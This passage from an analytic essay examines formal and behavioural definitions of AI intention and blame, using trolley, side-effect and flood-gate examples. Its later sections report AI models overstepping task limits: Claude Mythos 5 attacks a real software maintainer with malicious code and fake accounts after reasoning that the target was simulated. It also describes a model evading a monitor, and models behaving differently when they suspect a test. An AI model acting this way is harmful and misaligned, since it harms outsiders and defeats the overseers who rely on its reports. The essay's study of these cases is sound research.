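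Wilful blindness fits only partly. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, and Anthropic calls the model's assessment of its situation negligent, but there is no evidence that it avoided testing to stay ignorant. A second model ran long tests and wrongly concluded that it had reached a complete replica of the internet. It had the evidence and misread it, which is closer to the driver's mistake than to the doctor's. A third, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Its error was about permission, so a better forecast of whether the target was real would not have corrected it.

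The separate copies of Mythos 5 offer one possible benchmark for a reasonable algorithm, because they show what the same system concludes when it has not already committed to a plan. The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies saw each result without the preceding context, which included the instruction that there was no internet access. A reasonable agent would have given that instruction some weight, but less as contrary evidence accumulated.

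Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court could examine the care taken by Anthropic and the outside partner that built the exercises, rather than the models' beliefs. The instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise, and the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its released products. Anthropic had previously reported milder forms of the same behaviour, so this general kind of trouble was foreseeable, although its pre-release tests had not indicated anything so severe. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

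## Whether the definitions match people's judgments

A reasonable standard depends on what ordinary people think an agent should have foreseen. Many formal definitions also rely on ordinary judgment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, for example, argue that their definitions give insight into commonsense intuitions about puzzling cases. Psychologists can test such claims by asking people whether an agent in a story acted intentionally, permissibly or wrongly.

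### Working out why someone threw a switch

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their early version of the counterfactual definition on 100 online participants. In each story, a man called Hank throws a switch that turns a trolley from the main track onto a side track. Each track holds one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. At least one track always holds a single person, which gives 11 combinations. Participants answered yes or no to three questions: whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank threw it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he threw it in order to save the people on the main track.

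Participants found the act more permissible when it saved more people or killed fewer. They were less willing to permit killing the brother than killing a stranger, and less willing to permit saving the brother as more strangers were sacrificed. In every combination, they were more likely to infer that Hank intended to save people than that he intended to kill. They most often inferred that he intended to kill when the act saved no lives overall or killed the brother.

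To predict these answers, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' program models an observer who doesn't know what Hank wants. It generates many possible Hanks. Most want people to live, a few want people to die, and just over half count a brother as worth 30 strangers. The program works out what each would do, discards those who would leave the switch alone, and counts how many of the rest acted in order to harm someone. If the switch saves five people and kills one, most well-meaning Hanks would throw it, so there is little reason to suspect the real one. If it saves one stranger and kills two, the Hanks who would throw it are mainly malicious, so there is more reason to suspect him. There is less reason if the person saved is his brother.

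Let p be the resulting probability that Hank intended harm, and d the number of lives saved minus the number lost. The predicted probability that a participant permits the act is

0.8 / (1 + e^(−7(0.3 − p))) + 0.2 / (1 + e^(−0.3d)).

The first term depends only on suspicion and the second only on the number of lives. Suppose the act saves five people and kills one, so d is 4. The formula gives 0.80 if p is 0.1 but 0.31 if p is 0.5, although the act saves just as many people in both cases.

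The model's predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.97, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fitted the model to those same answers, so the correlation is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of new answers would be. The experiment used only the plain trolley layout, in which nobody's death is a means of saving anyone. It therefore tested how people infer what Hank wanted, but not whether they distinguish means from side effects as the definition does.

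Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on the legal scholar John Mikhail, who reported in 2007 that people find throwing the switch less permissible in the loop case than in the plain case. The same number of lives is at stake in both cases, so in the model the whole difference must come from intention. But by their definition, the agent in the loop case intends to hit the man, not to kill him, so intention explains the difference only if being hit itself counts as harm.

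Other evidence also suggests that people's judgments depend on whether harm is a means or a by-product. Royzman and Baron found in 2002 that people judge an act more moral when its harm is a by-product, according to *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* by Ziano, Wang and colleagues. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) write that moral judgments can change dramatically depending on whether an agent intended the good effect or the bad one. The loop itself produced a smaller change in the 42-country survey by Awad and colleagues, lowering approval by nine percentage points.

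### Wrongness and punishment

People's judgments also depend on which moral question they are answering. Fiery Cushman found in 2008 that people give more weight to what an act caused when they judge punishment than when they judge wrongness. According to *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments*, judgments of permissibility followed the same pattern as those of wrongness, and judgments of blame followed the same pattern as those of punishment. Cushman proposed a separate mental process for each pair. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* adds that intent, which for Cushman means beliefs and desires together, often accounts for most of the variation in people's answers.

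Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness gives the flood-gate agent a score of 0.9 for the farmhouse whether the house floods or the water happens to drain away. If Cushman is right, people would blame the agent more when the house floods. Beckers's definition fits this pattern better because it requires the agent to have caused the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can reply that they treat causation as a separate ingredient of responsibility, but then their score measures something closer to wrongness than to what people call blame.

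### The chairman who did not care

Knobe (2003) poses a more direct challenge in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In the first, a company's vice-president tells its chairman that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The second version replaces "harm" with "help" throughout.

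Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the help, 77% said he had *not* helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern when he gave 42 people a military story. When a lieutenant who cared only about capturing a hill knowingly sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When the same order took them out of danger, 70% said he had not taken them out of danger intentionally. Psychologists call this asymmetry the side-effect effect.

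The counterfactual definition gives the same answer for harm and help. Suppose the profit is worth 10 to the chairman and the effect on the environment is worth nothing to him. If the profit were guaranteed whether or not he started the programme, he would have no reason to start it, so he intends the profit. If instead only the effect on the environment were guaranteed, he would still start the programme for the profit, so he does not intend that effect. This is a particular problem for Ward and colleagues, because they define "intentionally causes", which is close to the phrase in Knobe's question.

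Other definitions account for only half of the result. Ashton's formula for oblique intent implies that the chairman obliquely intends the harm, but unless it is restricted to harmful outcomes, it implies that he obliquely intends the help too. Bratman allows that people can do something intentionally without intending it, which fits the harm. But the chairman acts just as knowingly when the outcome is help, so his knowledge alone cannot explain why people judge the two cases differently.

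Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions of blame and praise match people's judgments better than their definition of intention does, because only praise requires the agent to have intended the outcome. On a scale from 0 to 6, Knobe's participants rated blame for the bad side effects at 4.8 on average and praise for the good ones at 1.4.

### Doubts about the question

Some psychologists think Knobe's participants called the harm intentional because they had no better way to say that the chairman knew what he was doing. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, people who could choose among several descriptions rarely called a bad side effect intentional. They distinguished causing it "knowingly" from causing it "intentionally", much as the Model Penal Code does. The experiments in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2021) suggest that people also interpret the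 questions about harm and help differently. They seem to take the harm question to ask whether the chairman acted intentionally while knowing that harm would follow, and the help question to ask either whether helping was itself his intentional action or why he acted.

The effect also varies with the setting. Lau and Reisenzein (2016) reported four experiments with 565 German speakers in *Evidence for the Context Dependence of the Side-Effect Effect*. In the first, most participants did not call the bad side effects intentional.

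These findings help defend a definition that aims to capture what an agent acts *in order to* achieve, which is what Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked about Hank. They do not show that the ordinary word "intentionally" has that meaning. The asymmetry also does not seem to be only about morality. In an example by the philosopher Edouard Machery, someone pays a dollar extra for an extra-large drink, and people say that he paid the dollar intentionally, though paying was not his goal. Machery argues that people call a side effect intentional when the agent accepts it as a drawback of getting a benefit. On that view, the flood-gate agent intentionally floods the farmhouse.

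Knobe later suggested that people call an outcome intentional when the agent's attitude toward it is favourable enough, and that moral considerations determine how favourable it has to be. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) found some support for this kind of account. In their studies, the attitude that people assume by default best explained judgments of intentionality, and changing that default changed the judgments as predicted.

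### Changing the attitude instead of the outcome

In *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, Quillien and German (2021) propose that, in ordinary thinking, an agent did X intentionally if its attitude toward X caused X in the usual way, by influencing what the agent decided to do. The attitude can be positive, neutral or negative.

In their counterfactual test for intention, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep the agent's preferences fixed, guarantee the outcome, and check whether the agent's choice changes. Quillien and German instead change how much the agent cares about the outcome and check whether the outcome changes. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had already suggested that some aspects of intention might require changing utilities instead of removing outcomes.

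The asymmetry then follows from how people judge causes. They imagine alternatives to what happened, and normal or proper alternatives come to mind more readily. The chairman ought to care about the environment, so people imagine a chairman who does. That chairman would have refused the harmful programme but still started the helpful one, so the real chairman's indifference seems to have caused the harm but not the benefit.

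Whether people would say the flood-gate agent flooded the farmhouse intentionally depends on how much more it would have had to care about the house to save it. It values the house at 10 and would close the gates by hand if it valued the house at more than 12/0.9, or about 13.3. People who think the agent should have cared that little bit more would tend to call the flood intentional. If closing the gates cost 1,200 instead, the agent could spare the farmhouse only by letting the village flood. It would do so only if it valued the farmhouse above 50/0.9, or about 56, which is more than all five village houses together. Few people would expect that of it, so they should be less inclined to call the flood intentional. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the flood is unintended in both cases.

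Quillien and German tested their proposal in six studies. In the first, 195 participants read 19 short statements about a woman called Anne, for example that she was sweating or that she stole a pound of peaches. Half the participants rated how intentional each event was, and half rated how much it depended on whether she wanted it. The two sets of average ratings correlated at 0.96. Another study repeated the chairman's story with 198 people. On a scale from 1 to 9, agreement that his lack of concern had caused the effect averaged 7.2 for the harm and 4.4 for the help. Agreement that he had acted intentionally averaged 7.3 for the harm and 3.1 for the help.

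Quillien and German acknowledge that the asymmetry in those ratings might be another side-effect effect, so they tested a prediction that rival theories do not make. In their scenario, a committee of two approves a professor's request for computers. Mr A nearly always votes yes and Mr B nearly always votes no, but this time both vote yes. Models of causal judgment predict that the unusual vote will seem the more important cause if both votes are necessary, and the less important one if either is enough. Ratings of intentionality from about 130 participants followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, Mr B scored 5.7 and Mr A 5.2 when approval needed both votes, but Mr B scored 4.8 and Mr A 5.4 when it needed only one. None of the formal definitions of intention takes into account how someone usually votes.

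People agree with the formal definitions about some unusual cases. In one of Quillien and German's stories, which resembles the one about Louis and his uncle, Alice is driving to buy a gun to kill Bob when she runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be Bob. Agreement that she killed him intentionally averaged 2.8 out of 7, compared with 6.8 when she recognised him and accelerated. In another study, a bowler knocks down pins that he believes are almost impossible to move. Across this and two similar stories, participants thought the agent hardly believed he would succeed (2.2 out of 7) but still leaned towards calling the result intentional (4.6). This supports Ashton's view that an agent can directly intend an unlikely result.

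Luck is harder to account for. Quillien and German describe an earlier experiment by Knobe in which Jake, a poor shot, aims at a bull's-eye in a contest. His hand slips, but the bullet hits the bull's-eye anyway. In this case, 28% of people said that he hit it intentionally, compared with 79% when he was an expert. But if he is trying to kill his aunt from a great distance and hits her by luck, most people say that he killed her intentionally. Quillien and German concede that current models of causal judgment do not clearly predict this. They also say that their definition could not simply be programmed into a computer, because it depends on people's existing sense of what causes what. Programming it would also require specifying how much an agent *ought* to care about each outcome, which is as hard as specifying a reasonable standard of foresight.

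### Longer chains of causes

People also judge an agent less harshly when its act leads to harm through several intermediate events. *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* reports three experiments with 1,302 participants, in which longer causal chains or weaker links made moral judgments more lenient. The effects were small once the researchers controlled for factors that had varied with chain length in earlier studies.

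Engelmann and Waldmann studied the same relationship in *How causal structure, causal strength, and foreseeability affect moral judgments*. Engelmann (2022) explains it in *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*: a causal chain can make the connection between act and harm seem weaker, so people think the agent was less able to foresee the harm.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula fits this explanation well, because in it a chain affects blame only by changing the probability of the outcome. Suppose the diverted water had to pass three old sluices to reach the farmhouse, and each would let it through with probability 0.9. The probability of a flood would then be 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the agent's blame relative to doing nothing would fall from 0.9 to 0.73. If every link were certain, the chain would not reduce the agent's blame.

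### When an AI system carries out the act

When one person tells another to commit a crime, people tend to hold the one who carries it out more responsible. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, asked 90 people in the UK about a case in which Adam instructs Ben to attack a woman and the attack kills her. On ratings scaled to total 100 across the two men, Ben received 58 for causing the death and 54 for blame.

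Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, replaced one of the two people with an AI system. In the basic story, a user asks the system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the AI and the user each caused the losses and how much each was to blame. The AI scored 80 for causing the losses and 78 for blame, while the user scored 42 and 45.

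A second study, with about 160 participants, varied whether the user or the AI chose the goal and the means. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, the user received more blame than the AI (87 to 47), although the AI was closer to the harm. When the AI chose hacking as the means, it received more blame than the user (74 to 50). Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no difference (73 to 49). In a third study, the AI gave the instruction and a person carried it out. The table compares the average blame ratings.

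| Instruction | Who instructs whom | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the one who hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking | User instructs AI | 87 | 47 |
| Make money by hacking | AI instructs person | 57 | 87 |
| Make money | User instructs AI | 50 | 74 |
| Make money | AI instructs person | 26 | 94 |

When both the human and the AI knew the plan was to hack accounts, participants blamed the human more in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people regard an AI as less free to refuse an instruction. A formula based only on the difference each agent made would not account for this. When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, yet they blamed the user nearly twice as much. They also thought the AI was less able to foresee the losses, which may explain part of the gap.

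Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. In the story where the user only asked for money, describing the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. All five studies used one kind of crime and participants from the UK and the US, so the numbers may differ for other crimes or in other countries.

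### Whether a definition should match

Ordinary judgment matters in court. Cheung and colleagues quote an English ruling that a court must decide causation "as a properly instructed and reasonable jury would decide it", so a company that relied on a definition no jury would accept could badly misjudge its liability. But the law also corrects people's instincts. It generally treats someone who orders a killing as at least as culpable as the killer, although participants in Cheung and colleagues' study blamed the killer more. Likewise, a court should not halve a user's blame because an engineer's diagram shows two boxes instead of one.

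A designer could skip definitions and use a language model to predict what people would say. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models with human judgments of responsibility and blame on 7,639 questions. The models only partly matched the human judgments, though larger models did better. The human answers came from two psychology experts, and the researchers kept only the questions on which both agreed. The benchmark therefore leaves out disputed cases, where a designer would most need help.

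Even a definition that perfectly predicted people's judgments would not always be a good rule for a machine. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' best-fitting model, many people count a brother as worth 30 strangers, and nobody should build that preference into a family's rescue robot. Knobe himself warned that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal" on what is truly intentional.

For engineers, a mismatch between a definition and people's judgments is useful as a sign that a rule leaves something out. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, point out that moral judgment also depends on the victim's mind, including whether the victim consented and can suffer, which the definitions of intention and blame ignore. A machine that avoided only intended harm could also behave exactly as the chairman did, causing harm it foresaw, and people would blame it or its makers. The designer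 can prevent this with a separate limit on foreseen harm, without deciding whether the chairman acted "intentionally".

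## Whether intention can be read from an AI system's behaviour

The chairman in Knobe's story says what he wants, so readers only have to decide what to call his action. An engineer examining a trained AI system usually has no reliable statement of its aims. The beliefs and utilities that the formal definitions require may not exist in the system in any readable form. But the engineer can observe what the system does and how its behaviour changes with the circumstances.

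### Guaranteeing an outcome and watching for a change

Ward and colleagues turn their definition of intention into a test of behaviour. The original definition compares expected utilities in the agent's own causal model. The behavioural version uses a model of the actual environment and needs no utilities. It treats the system as a "policy oracle", a rule that gives the policy the system would adopt under each possible intervention. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if

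- the outcome belongs to a set of outcomes that its usual policy produces,
- it would adopt a different policy if that whole set were certain to happen anyway, and
- no smaller set would have this effect.

As in the original definition, the guarantee for each outcome may cover only some settings.

Engineers could run this test on the flood-gate agent without knowing its utilities. If they built a wall around the village, the agent would do nothing instead of diverting the river, so it intends to keep the village dry. If they fitted a motor to the gates, the agent would close them, so it also intends to avoid the heavy labour. If the farmhouse had a 0.9 probability of flooding whatever the agent did, the agent would still divert the river, so it does not intend to flood the farmhouse. The belief-based definition gave the same results.

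Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system maximises expected utility under every intervention and prefers its usual policy to an alternative only when the usual policy is strictly better. The second condition deals with ties. Under the belief-based definition, the flood-gate agent intends the river to enter the side channel, because doing nothing would be just as good as diverting if the river were certain to enter the channel anyway. But if the agent kept diverting in that case, its behaviour would not change, and the behavioural test would miss the intention.

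The first condition implies that the agent knows about the intervention. If the engineers built the wall without the agent's knowledge, the agent would keep diverting the river, and they would wrongly conclude that it did not intend to protect the village.

The test can also attribute intentions to very simple devices. A thermostat turns the heating off when the sun warms the room, so it behaviourally intends a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, but they think it is more appropriate for systems that are better described as maximising utility.

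### Trials on game agents and GPT-4

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, no longer headed for the end when a coin lay in front of it, so they conclude that this agent did intend to get the coin.

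The first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. It might have mattered only in combination with other reasons. To rule this out, a tester would have to guarantee the coin together with every other possible set of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. In one trial, a user wrote that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the message added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended aspirin if the user was not allergic to it. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help.

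In another trial, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed, but if the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey". Once the user had said it, GPT-4 went back to hinting at bananas. By the behavioural test, it therefore intended to make the user say both "monkey", as the means, and "banana", as the end.

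The banana trials are more a check on the test than evidence about GPT-4, because GPT-4's instructions stated the goal. The apple is also a poor example of an unintended outcome. The definition calls for guaranteeing outcomes that the usual policy produces, and hints about bananas do not make people say "apple". A better control would be a by-product of the hints, such as the user thinking about smoothies.

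The test gave a doubtful result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that explained how to make something dangerous. GPT-4 translated it, but refused when the user named the product and claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user, because it refused once the user claimed to have the knowledge.

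Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the product, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. If so, it did not intend to teach the user. Alternatively, it may have understood the text from the start, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have taught the user intentionally.

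On both readings, GPT-4 refused because the user named the product, not because the user already knew how to make it. A tester could check this by naming the product without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the original trial would not be evidence that it intended to teach the user. Other trials need similar controls, because a guarantee expressed in words usually conveys something else too. For instance, the sentence about the ambulance also suggests that someone has taken the symptoms seriously.

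### Comparing meanings instead of words

Ward and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 had changed its policy if the meaning of its answer changed. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the wording can change even when nothing else does. One way to remove this randomness is to rerun the model on a changed prompt with random draws that fit its original answer. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) that such reruns can mislead because they always make the originally chosen words more likely.

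In one example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Rerunning the model word by word makes option 2 more likely in the second scene, so a cautious player seems to become reckless.

Pona and colleagues instead classify each action by its meaning, such as cautious or courageous. They infer which kind of action the player would take in the new scene and choose among the actions of that kind. For example, the model might normally pick options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, where option 2 is courageous and the other two are cautious. If the player would certainly be cautious, the probabilities of options 1 and 3 are divided by their total of 0.5, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. In experiments with a text-based game, short biographies and online comments, this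 method preserved the meaning of the original behaviour better than word-by-word reruns.

An expert or another language model still has to choose the categories. If the categories for the aspirin trial were "gives medical advice" and "refuses to answer", both of GPT-4's answers would count as advice, and the test would show no change. The result of an intention test can therefore depend on how the tester groups actions, just as the agent's intention in the loop case depended on which variables the modeller chose.

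### How close a policy comes to causing an event

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, start from an event that has already happened, such as a collision, and measure how effectively the agent's policy promoted it. They use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. From any state, a program can calculate the probability of reaching the event under the agent's policy (P), under the policy most likely to reach it (Pmax) and under the policy least likely to reach it (Pmin). Two measures follow:

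- the *scope of agency*, Pmax − Pmin, is how much influence the agent had;
- the *intention quotient*, (P − Pmin)/(Pmax − Pmin), is 1 if the agent did as much as possible to bring the event about and 0 if it did as much as possible to avoid it.

For a sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average both measures, weighting the quotient towards moments when the agent had more influence. In their case study, they draw a conclusion only if the scope of agency is at least 0.5. A quotient of at least 0.75 then counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and a quotient of 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. If the result is unclear, the program generates similar scenarios and includes them in the averages.

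In the case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. In the original scenario, one driving policy had a quotient of 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18 because the car could do little to change the outcome. The program therefore varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. The table gives the results for this policy and two others.

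| Driving policy | Scenarios used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| 2 | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

The program keeps adding scenarios until the averages allow a conclusion, so a policy near a threshold has repeated chances to cross it. The analyst also chooses how far the scenarios may vary, which affects the scope of agency.

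A more basic problem is that the quotient depends only on the probability of the event, so it cannot be used to distinguish an aim from a side effect that always accompanies it. The table applies the method to the flood-gate agent's decision to divert the river.

| Event | P | Pmax | Pmin | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The village stays dry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
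| There is no heavy labour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The farmhouse floods | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

All three events have the highest possible quotient, although the agent would rather keep the farmhouse dry. Multiplying the quotient by the scope of agency gives P − Pmin, which is 0.9 for the farmhouse. For a single decision, this is the largest difference in probability in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness formula, before any reduction for cost. The only change is that the modeller's probabilities replace the agent's. The method therefore measures something closer to blame than to intention.

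Similarly, driving policy 1 might belong to a car that aims to hit pedestrians or to one that aims only to arrive quickly. Extra scenarios help to tell these apart only if they separate the collision from the other benefits of driving fast. For the flood-gate agent, an analyst could add a second channel that protects the village equally well, has no added drawbacks and misses the farmhouse. The agent would use that channel, and its quotient for flooding the farmhouse would fall to 0.

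If no scenario separates the two outcomes, a simulation could still apply Ward and colleagues' test. If the pedestrian were certain to be hurt whatever the car did, a car in a hurry would still drive fast, but a car whose only aim was to hurt the pedestrian would have no reason to.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues say their method finds only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because it leaves out the agent's beliefs. It also requires an accurate model of the environment. If the agent is a neural network, an engineer must first translate it into a policy for that model.

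### Different beliefs behind the same behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that observing a system in one environment may not reveal what it would do in another, even if the observer can measure the goal the system maximises and the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original environment.

In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients recover 40% of the time with A and 60% of the time with B. Four in ten patients have a particular level of blood pressure. Among them, half recover with A and all recover with B. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who all have this blood pressure because of another medication they take.

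Nobody has observed how the other six in ten would respond at that blood pressure. If none of them recovered, the overall recovery rate would be 20% with A and 40% with B. If all of them recovered, the rates would be 80% and 100%. These ranges overlap, so two systems that have behaved identically so far could rank the treatments differently for the new patients. An observer can rule out a treatment only if its best possible result is worse than the other's worst possible result.

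Observing the system in more environments narrows these ranges. However, if the observer knows that part of the environment will change but not how, they cannot rule out any treatment. The same is true if the system pursues a substitute for the measured goal and nobody knows how closely the two are related.

Behaviour also reveals only part of what a system believes about harm. Bellot and colleagues say that a treatment harms a patient who would have done better with the alternative. B cannot harm the four in ten patients with that blood pressure, because all of them recover with it. Among the other six in ten, a third recover with A and two-thirds fail to recover with B, but these rates do not show whether any patients would recover with A and not with B. The system might therefore believe that giving B instead of A harms nobody, or that it harms up to a third of this group, which is 20%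 of all patients. The printed formula for these limits uses the recovery rate for B where it needs the failure rate. As printed, it implies that a treatment that cures everyone harms everyone if the alternative also cures everyone.

### Reflexes, roles and plans

Researchers particularly want to know what an AI system intends when it may be deceiving someone. To evaluate a deception detector, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples are lacking, because each label requires a claim about what the model believes and wants.

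Intention is hard to read from behaviour partly because a deceptive act may be only a learned response. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to describe loan applicants of certain nationalities more critically, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model fooled the monitor, but Smith and colleagues would expect this to be a reflex until further investigation showed otherwise.

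Ward and colleagues' test could help to distinguish the two. Suppose the dog's owner already believes the dog needs to go out but takes a minute to find her shoes. If the dog whined to create that belief, it would have no further reason to whine. If it had only learned that whining opens the door, it would continue until the door opened. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest changing a language model's prompt to vary its beliefs, then measuring how its actions change.

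Researchers often get a language model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scenario, which the model may treat as an instruction to play a role. GPT-4 may also have been playing a role in the trial where it tried to make a user say "banana". A prompt can also change what a model believes, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one may still be honest. In a test of intention, a prompt meant to guarantee one outcome may change the model's other beliefs too.

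### Telling a model that its target is real

The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity test that the institute ran in July 2026. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted. As in the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, the model had reasoned that its targets were simulated.

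The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes how the institute replayed the test in a simulation without internet access. The investigators edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it about the situation. After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions.

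These replays varied what the model knew about a harm, so they tested whether it disregarded harm it could foresee, not whether it intended the harm. The equivalent in the flood-gate case would be to tell the agent that a family lives in the farmhouse. If it still diverted the river, the engineers would learn that it gives the family too little weight, but not that it diverted the river in order to flood their home.

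A test of intention would guarantee an outcome instead. For example, the investigators could write in the summary that the model had already solved the exercise in another way. If it then left the maintainer alone, this would be evidence that it had attacked to solve the exercise. They could also leave the exercise unsolved and write that someone else had already harmed the maintainer in the same way. If the model still attacked, this would suggest that harming the maintainer was not its aim. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably trying to complete its assigned task, but they consider its motivation difficult to analyse. If they are right about the task, we would expect both results.

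An explicit ban had a much larger effect than information about the maintainer. When the investigators kept the 16 additions and included a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The model's beliefs during the attack are also uncertain. Its answers to direct questions may not reflect the beliefs that guided its actions, and it often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers also use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the investigators found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning". A model that reasons this way might also disbelieve a guarantee, and a test of intention would then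 show no change even if the model had intended the outcome.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for not attacking, so it might attack if doing so were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, so they might behave differently in a situation they did not recognise as a test.
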